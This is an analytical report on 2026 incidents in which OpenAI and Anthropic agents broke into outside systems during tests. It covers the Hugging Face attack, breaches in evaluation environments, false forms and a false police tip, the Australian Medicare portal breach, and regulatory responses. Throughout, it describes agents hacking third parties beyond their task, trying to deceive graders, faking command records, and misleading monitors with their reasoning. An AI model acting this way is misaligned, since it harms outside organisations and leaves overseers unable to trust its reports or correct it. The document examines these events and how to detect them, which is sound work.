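The three researchers also had too much material to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

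Two other outsiders examined the attack. The security firm CrowdStrike validated some of OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI does not specify which ones, and CrowdStrike was working in support of OpenAI's lawyers. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its own logs, producing the only detailed record of the attack that does not come from OpenAI. It did this with a Chinese open-weight model run on its own hardware, because the safeguards on other companies' models could not distinguish investigators from attackers.

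### Twelve hundred agents and a check that did not exist

OpenAI's report doesn't give the total number of agents involved. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 used the main message board and posted over 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% were copies of the research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Their interpretation of the motive also differs from OpenAI's. Agents worked out within hours how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. But they concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that a grader would inspect their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this grader, and broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the grader worked. OpenAI ran no such check, so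 the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online, an explanation Fortune (2026) had already reported in July. There is evidence for this and also for the view that they were interested in the grader. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model pick each agent's main motive, and it chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. They did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives are often hard to separate.

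The difference still affects what a regulator should ask next. If the agents were only trying to get answers, a developer could fix much of the problem by keeping answers out of reach. If they were trying to make cheating look legitimate, the records of their behaviour are at risk too.

The two reports seem to conflict on whether agents managed to falsify records of their actions. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it saw to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, around 7% of their set, in which agents had faked the record of a command. In one test, the transcript shows a harmless command that should have returned "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The statements could both be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one the researchers received, but neither report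 addresses this. All the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' preparations for them remained visible, but subtler fakes would have been harder to find.

The agents' reasoning contained plenty of evidence that the attack was outside their task, and a few wrote that it might be unethical. One agent refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to do so.

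### What nobody outside OpenAI checked

The two reports agree on which models took part, on the sequence of events from 8 to 13 July, and on the role of the impossible tasks. They also agree that the agents mostly tried to deceive automated graders and rarely tried to deceive people. This agreement is worth less than it would be between two fully separate inquiries, because both reports rely on OpenAI's records and OpenAI had read the outsiders' drafts. The outsiders did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. They left several matters open:

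- **The missed warnings.** The researchers saw a single transcript from before 6 July and no messages from the old board. OpenAI assured them that they had missed no critical steps. Its own report records that it preserved the old Artifactory's storage, so the messages may still exist.
- **Other victims.** OpenAI reports that agents misused accounts on a few other services. Whether the agents had attacked anyone else from the same message board was out of scope, as was their takeover of OpenAI's own systems.
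- **The safeguards.** OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. No outsider tested this, or assessed its planned fixes.
- **The origin of the behaviour.** The findings about training come from OpenAI alone.

Before the reports appeared, METR had described what it thought a full investigation would involve. According to The Decoder, investigators would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and examine whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

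The missed warnings are probably the most serious gap, because a regulator would most want to know when OpenAI's staff first saw the problem and what they did about it. OpenAI's account embarrasses the company, which is a good reason to believe it. But a company can admit to three missed warnings and leave out a fourth, and METR and Redwood had no way to find out whether OpenAI had done so.

### Where the reporting broke down

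Hugging Face spoke about the attack first because OpenAI had not noticed it, so the most obvious failure was in detection. OpenAI took about nine days to detect the attack, counting from the first theft of data on 11 July. It took much longer to recognise the behaviour that led to the attack. An OpenAI team had partly seen it in late May, almost eight weeks before the company connected it to the attack.

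The earlier sightings also suggest a failure of judgement. The only outside notice of them that OpenAI records is its report of a software flaw to JFrog. The takeover of Artifactory on 26 June would probably have counted as a "control incident" under the voluntary US definition from October, since agents had defeated a security control without being instructed to. OpenAI knew about the takeover by 5 July, six days before the break-in. A regulator notified then could have asked why the tests were about to restart, but it would have had only two days to do so.

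Once OpenAI had made the connection, it was quick to tell at least Hugging Face and the public, but its first public account was incomplete. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that on 21 July OpenAI attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. By August, OpenAI was calling the second model an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it had also added that agents had used four accounts on outside services and that its forthcoming model Astra was not involved. According to the August report, which gave some context for the statement about Astra, a different model from the same family had taken part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

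None of this shows that OpenAI lied. Companies often correct their first accounts of an attack, and Dubach argues that openly dated corrections are a sign that reporting is working. But OpenAI could have misled a regulator without lying. If an official had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the incident team could have honestly answered that it knew of no connection, even though the agents had by then been posting messages about Hugging Face on OpenAI's own server for nine days.

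## Anthropic's searches of its own test records

Anthropic knew as little about its models' behaviour that month as OpenAI did about its own. One Anthropic model had broken into outside systems in January 2026 and others had done so from April, but the company began searching its test records only after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. By October Anthropic had published three sets of findings, and the second and third both included events that happened before the first was published.

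### Three breaches in 141,006 runs

Anthropic began its search on Thursday 23 July with the records of its cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well its Claude models can attack computer systems. It looked for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all cyber evaluations. The review covered 141,006 runs, and by 24 July Anthropic had found three breaches of outside organisations, spread across six of them.

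All six were exercises built by Irregular, a contractor that tests models for AI developers. Claude had to break into a practice machine and bring back a flag, as in OpenAI's test. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other and the machines were online.

Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, so in four runs it attacked a real company with the same name. It took login credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets,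 broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

On Monday 27 July Anthropic told Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations, one of which it could not reach at first. The other two had noticed nothing. A regulator waiting for a victim to complain would therefore have heard nothing either, and Anthropic deserves credit for looking. (Its post mentions notices to the victims, Irregular and PyPI, but none to a government authority.)

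The search took only about a day and found breaches dating back to April. Anthropic could have found the earliest of them months before if it had been running such searches routinely. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic admitted that its monitoring had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside contractors. It had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

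Sampling works well for finding common problems but badly for finding rare ones. Suppose a company has six bad runs among its transcripts and reviews a random 10% of them all. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad run is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. With a 1% sample, it is about 6%. If the sample does contain a bad run, the reviewer still has to recognise it.

### The fourth breach

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation of the breaches, Anthropic staff found a set that the July search had missed. The models in these tests had also been connected to the internet. In one test, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

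Anthropic explained the omission in a post on 9 September. It had used an AI agent for the July search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The mistake seems to have been more in choosing which transcripts to examine than in reading them. Readers could not judge from the figure of 141,006 runs whether the search was exhaustive, because it did not show how many runs the company should have examined.

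Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July. The transcripts included training runs, many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of subagents (helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work). A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known breaches again and no others of similar or greater severity.

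Finding all four breaches again is a useful but weak check on the second search. A search that catches 70% of breaches would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24), and one that catches half would do so about once in 16 attempts. The people who designed the second search also knew what those four breaches looked like.

Anthropic found the fourth breach in August. Its long post of 31 August discusses the three breaches from July and an incident in British government tests, but does not mention the fourth breach, which the company disclosed nine days later. Anthropic may have needed the time to notify the victims and finish the larger search, and nine days is short by the standards of 2026. Still, anyone who took the August post as a full account of the known breaches would have been wrong.

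### What Anthropic took back

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the first three breaches in the September post. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, mainly because Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. That claim about Claude's belief rested largely on its chain of thought, in which it repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated.

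Anthropic's researchers then tested the claim by restarting the models from points partway through the transcripts and changing the evidence in front of them. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the task history, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

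In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism about newer models. When researchers reran the episode, the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. The September summary of the Opus 4.7 breach also states that the model deleted records, a fact the July post left out.

The July report was more reliable on which organisations the models had attacked than on why. This does not look like concealment, since Anthropic published the corrections itself and released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine. But a regulator that receives a report within a week of discovery should probably treat the explanation as provisional, particularly if it favours the company.

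### Visa forms and a false tip

Anthropic's claim in September covered only breaches as bad as the four it knew about. There were far more incidents that were less serious. On 27 September, News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) relayed an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic actions. The total included unsuccessful attempts, and some incidents came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Most had caused no known harm, and many were not yet public.

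On 9 October, Anthropic published some of its own cases, which it judged significantly less severe than the four breaches. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: running commands on somebody else's server, submitting real forms, accessing restricted data, and using link-shortening services to get round limits on a web tool.

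According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, the review that began in July concentrated on cybersecurity tests with the internet switched off. Anthropic later extended it to tests that deliberately used live websites, and to internal use and training runs with internet access. In a test that uses live websites, a connection to a government website is not a warning sign, because the model is supposed to be browsing, so a reviewer has to look at what the model did on the site.

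The best-known cases were of this kind. The research model that filed the 20 visa applications had a practice form, but the form failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, it wrote as a member of the public who recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description. The page contained no description of a suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

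Other cases came closer to hacking. Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when the tool returned an error. The model found a script on the site that returned any file requested, read the script's own code, found a flaw in it, and ran its calculations on the university's server. In another case, a company researcher was using Mythos 5 for ordinary work when the model found a way to query a state agency's database without paying the fee.

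Anthropic's explanation of the police tip was more careful than its explanations in July. It wrote that, based on the transcript, Claude seemed to have been producing sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but that further analysis might change this view. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request, so the public learned of the two most striking cases largely from the State Department and the Philadelphia police. The White House responded by declaring incident reporting mandatory.

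### How long each discovery took

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports a police statement that the model sent the tip on 18 July, that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and that the company told the police on 7 October. ITmedia dates the notice to 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks. Anthropic and the police met that day, which may explain the difference.

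The visa dates are less exact. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports one application in May, 19 in August, and a notice to the State Department on 8 October. The Polish broadcaster RMF24, citing Axios, puts the discovery in late September.

| Event | When it happened (2026) | Detection lag | Reporting lag to those affected | Made public |
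|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three breaches | From April | About three to four months for the earliest | 3 days (longer for one victim) | 30 July |
| Opus 4.6 breach | January | Six to eight months | Anthropic gave no date | 9 September |
| First visa application | May | About four to five months | One to two and a half weeks | 9 October |
| Other 19 visa applications | August | Three weeks to two months | One to two and a half weeks | 9 October |
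| False police tip | 18 July | 72 days | 9 days | 9 October |

In each case where both delays are known, Anthropic took much longer to discover the event than to report it. The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable, but 72 of the 81 days passed before Anthropic discovered the event. If a rule had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, the police would have heard six days sooner. The rule would have made no difference to the three July breaches, except for the victim Anthropic could not reach.

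The reporting delays did get longer, though. Anthropic told two victims of serious breaches within three days, but took nine days to disclose a false tip in a murder case. The police system had flagged the tip as spam, so no investigator acted on it, but the delay could have mattered if a detective had seen it.

The August visa applications are harder to excuse than the first one. By then Anthropic had publicly promised to monitor its evaluations more closely, and it spent that month tightening its cybersecurity tests. Yet a live-web test kept submitting forms to the State Department. Anthropic either knew about the test's weakness or would have found it by looking at the transcripts from May. In October the company cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring worked.

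### When the monitor believes the model

Searching every transcript would not be enough, because AI models do most of the reading and can be misled. Anthropic tested whether one of its newer monitors, which examines transcripts after the fact, would have caught the first three breaches. In the incident involving Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, so Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the breach. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true.

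When the researchers removed the written reasoning and left only the model's actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Ignoring the chain of thought seems better in that case, but not in the research model's breach. The monitor would have flagged that breach, though probably only because the model's reasoning identified the harm. Running the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, would presumably have caught both cases.

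Anthropic reports better results from its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, and has added another monitor aimed at incidents like these. At other developers, too, the model may affect what the monitor detects. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI has described recorded and simulated incidents in which agents tried to evade or disable its monitoring. A developer's own records can therefore be incomplete.

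### Estimating what is still unfound

Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an AI systems expert, quoted by Reuters, who suspects that the leading companies have had other incidents that they have not detected or disclosed. If two independent searches cover the same records, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking and releasing some fish and then checking how many in a second catch are marked.

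Suppose one search finds 30 incidents and another finds 40, and 20 of the incidents are found by both. The second search finds 20 of the first search's 30, which suggests that it catches about two thirds of all incidents. If the 40 incidents it finds are two thirds of the total, the total is 60.

30 × 40 / 20 = 60

Together the searches have found 30 + 40 − 20 = 50 different incidents, so about 10 remain unfound.

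The first of Anthropic's two big searches found three breaches, and the second found those three and one more. The same formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that none are left to find. But whenever the second search finds everything that the first one found, the formula returns the second search's own total, so the estimate would still be 4 if both searches had missed another 50 breaches.

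The method assumes that finding an incident in one search makes it no more or less likely to turn up in the other. Two searches by the same company, using the same family of models to read the records, will tend to find the same obvious cases, which makes the estimate too low. If there were 100 more incidents besides the 60 in the example, and neither search could detect them, perhaps because the model's reasoning made them look harmless, the results would still be 30, 40 and 20. The estimate would still be 60 when the true total was 160. The estimate can also be too high. If one search is better at spotting break-ins and the other at spotting false statements in forms, they will overlap less. With only five cases in common, the estimate would rise to 240.

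The estimate also assumes that the second search's success rate on the cases found by the first applies to everything else it covers. Anthropic's first search covered only cybersecurity tests, so its three finds cannot show how well the second would detect a visa application. The estimate also depends on what counts as one case. Anthropic treated four Opus 4.7 runs against the same company as a single incident, but the 20 visa applications could be counted as one case, two or 20.

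For these reasons, an estimate based on two of Anthropic's own searches would most likely be too low. A better second search would use a different kind of evidence, such as network logs, which record a connection to an outside system regardless of what the model wrote about it. METR could plausibly run such a search. Its agreement with Anthropic initially lasts eight weeks and gives it access to transcripts outside the period of the breaches, and to staff who may share confidential information. METR already knows about the four breaches, but it could search for lesser incidents before seeing Anthropic's list of them.

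### Counts from outside the company

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own cybersecurity tests. These occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. The institute chose the test and held the records, so the count does not depend on what a developer noticed or decided to publish.

According to Anthropic's August post, however, the institute ran Mythos 5 without its usual cyber safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access. The 8% therefore doesn't show how Claude behaves for ordinary customers, who use it with the safeguards on and rarely ask it to attack anything.

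The institute's 8% also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, so the gap doesn't show that the company missed nearly everything. Anthropic counted only runs that ended in a breach of a real organisation, while the institute counted any unsanctioned action. The institute's model also had internet access by design, whereas Anthropic was searching for models that had got online by mistake. In a third setting, an artificial version of the exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. A regulator that asks a developer how often its models misbehave needs to specify the test, the safeguards and what counts as misbehaviour, because any of these figures could be an honest answer.

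Irregular, a contractor that ran tests for several developers, is another outside source. Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular began its own investigation. On 30 July Anthropic urged other laboratories to search their records as it had done. Meta and Google also disclosed incidents in tests that Irregular ran, including Gemini's three break-ins, which Google made public only after a press inquiry. Once Irregular was investigating, a regulator might have learned more from one question to it than from separate questions to each of its clients.

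## The Australian Medicare portal: a late report and a parliamentary hearing

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. The agency that runs the site did not notice, and the government had no reason to question anyone until OpenAI emailed a government agency in September. Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's statements, a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, and almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from those messages.

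### What the agent did

The website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, belongs to Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. OpenAI had given a research task to an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of its public products. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the task was to look up public spending on skin disease medicines in communities in Victoria.

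The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal and found that the server would run commands sent through the public page for requesting statistics. It used such commands to read parts of the site's program files and settings, list other files, and create a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and officials said the portal held only aggregated figures.

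This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so both dates appear in press reports.

The official account of the agent's other activity changed. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that officials initially described the agent's contact with three other government websites as authorised access to public information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that, by the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government sites, including some non-public data.

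### Fifty-four days and twenty-nine days

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
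| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI gave notice 83 days after the breach. The breach went undetected for 54 days, and OpenAI took another 29 to report it. (TechRadar's figure of 84 probably counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.)

54 + 29 = 83

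OpenAI says it learned of the breach in August, and it could have done so no later than the 12th, so the discovery date falls between 1 and 12 August. That gives a detection lag of 43 to 54 days and a reporting lag of 29 to 40 days.

The delay in detection reflects how OpenAI monitored its own training. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of runs, prompted by its discovery on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. By then the breach had gone unnoticed for 31 days, and OpenAI then took up to 23 more days to find it. Live monitoring of the training run might have shortened both periods.

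The reporting delay reflects a decision by OpenAI, whose staff understood the breach well enough to write it up at least four weeks before the company reported it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, though the portal breach may not have met either definition.

OpenAI had been much faster in July, when it told Hugging Face within a day of finding the link. This may have been because Hugging Face was already looking for the culprit, while nobody in Australia was. Another possible reason, more favourable to OpenAI, is that by August it had many victims to contact. It has now notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

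OpenAI had access to ministers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the email arrived, according to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for about three weeks by then, but it is unclear whether Altman had. A year earlier, the company had requested a meeting between its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and the finance minister, Katy Gallagher, according to the Department of Finance's *Ministerial Meeting Brief*. Gallagher released the documents in November in her role as minister for government services.

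### The email and the two weeks after it

OpenAI sent its notice at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September to an address where the public can report security problems. The email concerned a "security vulnerability", and OpenAI wrote that its model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. That was accurate, but it reads more like a researcher's tip than an admission. Services Australia staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a routine check of the inbox.

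The agency's security staff began testing the claim the following Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after OpenAI's email, and the public about five days after that. In the meantime, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

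Albanese told reporters in New York that he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. He also promised to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). After receiving OpenAI's email, his government took 14 days to make a public statement, about half the time OpenAI had taken to send the email. Some of that time was needed for checking, but an email to the right person would probably have saved several days.

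The notice may also have been wrong about credentials, meaning passwords or similar keys. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any, but Dinheiro Vivo and Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* both later list them among the things it accessed. These accounts are second-hand and could be mistaken. If they are right, Services Australia still did not have a correct answer after four weeks of fact-finding, and it would have needed that answer first because an intruder who has the passwords can come back.

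### What the committee asked

Kwon flew to Sydney to appear on 6 October before Parliament's joint select committee on AI, which has 12 Labor, Liberal and independent members. Altman had declined to attend, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports. The committee's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI's response "was not good enough".

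He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. When the committee asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he replied that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that "in retrospect" OpenAI should have contacted ministers. Both explanations are plausible, and the second is consistent with the choice of inbox. In his reported answers, he did not say who had decided to wait or whether anyone had argued against it.

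In perhaps his most useful answer, Kwon accepted a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email.

Kwon said that OpenAI had found no cybersecurity events involving Australian websites beyond those already public, and would act if it found more. His answer was provisional, as he acknowledged, because OpenAI was still reviewing its tests going back to November 2025. The review covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than US$500,000 a day.

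Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. Anthropic had discovered the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police eight days before the hearing, and made it public three days after the hearing. Orr's answer was consistent with this because it was only about Australia, but a committee that wanted to know how Anthropic's models behaved would have needed to ask about other countries too.

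Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training, with an alarm that went off if they used the internet in unauthorised ways, and that it would now notify victims before it fully understood an incident. His one piece of evidence was that OpenAI had told the New South Wales state government about another hack the previous week within 48 hours. If the 48 hours ran from the hack itself, the two lags together had fallen from 83 days to two. That is a large improvement, but it is a single case, and OpenAI gave that notice days before it had to appear before the committee.

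### What the committee could compel

Committees of the Australian Parliament can normally summon witnesses and order them to produce documents. Under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either house can punish a refusal, or knowingly false evidence, as a contempt. The maximum penalty for a person is six months in prison or a A$5,000 fine. For a company it is a A$25,000 fine, which is roughly what OpenAI was spending on its log review every 50 minutes.

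The powers are also hard to use against people and records abroad. A committee in Sydney has no practical way to make a chief executive in California testify, or to search a server there. It can take evidence in private, which may persuade a company to hand over sensitive material. If OpenAI gave any evidence that way, it has not become public.

The hearing produced an apology, an explanation and some promises. The date of 12 August, which is needed to separate the two lags precisely, comes instead from documents that Gallagher released in November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. The date is better documented than Kwon's account, but the government presumably got it from OpenAI, so it is not independent of the company.

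### No duty to report, and no police investigation

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that for now they decided whether to report, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australia's existing reporting laws covered other organisations. CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* cites a minister's description of the critical infrastructure rules, which require certain operators to report cyber incidents. Those rules put the duty on the operator of the attacked system, which in this case did not know about the attack. Australian privacy law similarly requires an organisation to give notice when it loses personal information it holds, and nobody had found that the agent took any.

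The criminal law did not help much either. Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026) cites the Australian broadcaster ABC for the view that OpenAI had probably committed no offence. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry in writing that they had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of a report is a little odd, given that the prime minister had denounced the breach in front of the world's press. Without an investigation, no police investigator tried to obtain OpenAI's internal records.

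The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, supported a forensic investigation. The investigation could check OpenAI's account against the government's own server, which OpenAI did not control. It might settle whether the agent had opened any credentials, but it could not show when OpenAI's staff first read the transcript or what they said to each other during the four weeks before the email.

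### The review and the law it proposed

The government ran a rapid review of the case and on 10 November published the review's 18 recommendations, all of which it accepted, but not the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the main recommendations. The government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour. It should look at protecting developers who report promptly, with protections similar to existing limits on how the government may use what companies tell its cyber agencies. It should also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model they developed from causing harm.

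Albanese went further than the cautious wording, saying that Australia would make reporting mandatory and set up an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, through a bill due in 2027. The opposition welcomed the plan. David Shoebridge of the Greens called it a capitulation to the technology industry, because the government had promised only to consider the toughest measures. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that it is almost impossible to fine such rich companies enough, and that their leaders should be criminally liable.

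The "failure to prevent" offence seems aimed at cases where a developer says it did not know what its system was doing. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Under such an offence, a prosecutor could ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps to monitor its training runs, and not knowing what the agent was doing would be a weaker defence.

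The government has yet to announce how long companies will have to report. When that period begins matters at least as much as its length. If it begins when a company discovers an incident, as such deadlines usually do, the law would have covered OpenAI's 29-day delay after discovery but not the 54 days before it. It could even give companies a reason to search their records less thoroughly, since the reporting period would never begin for a breach they didn't find. Other duties under consideration, such as security controls at every stage of development and independent evaluation of models, might offset this.

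None of this will affect OpenAI's position in the Medicare case, where it is not expected to face any penalty. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws had they been in force.

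## The European AI Office's information requests

The European Union already has much of what Australia plans to introduce. Its AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, lets a regulator demand information from them, and sets fines for wrong answers. The reporting duty took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The Office sent its first information requests later in August, and in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about their models' behaviour.

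### From an incident report to a fine

The reporting duty covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, which could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyber offences, and chemical and biological incidents as examples of such harm. Under Article 55, developers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.

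If a report leaves questions open, the Commission can send an information request under Article 91. The Commission can require documents and any additional information it needs to check whether the developer complies with Article 55, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

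If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also open an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 outside experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request as much access as the company's own employees have, including to the model's weights and the machines that host it. The European Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would show what the testers are doing.

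Under the same regulation, the Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it may cast the most doubt on the independence of the outsiders who know these incidents best. METR, for example, might find the rule hard to satisfy because it has investigated OpenAI and made an agreement with Anthropic.

Article 93 of the amended AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission ask a developer to take measures to reduce a systemic risk if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer offers its own commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

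Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

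The Commission can fine a developer that acted "intentionally or negligently", so it does not have to prove that anyone lied. A company that searched its logs carelessly and then assured the AI Office it had no other incidents could be fined even if everyone involved believed the answer. This gives companies a reason to search properly before they reply, which most penalties for deception do little to encourage.

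These powers are less useful for finding out what happened in the past. An evaluation under Article 92 can show how a model behaves now, and might help explain an incident, as Anthropic's reruns of its own models did. But it can't show what an agent did on 11 July or when the developer's staff noticed, so the Commission has to rely on the records the developer sends.

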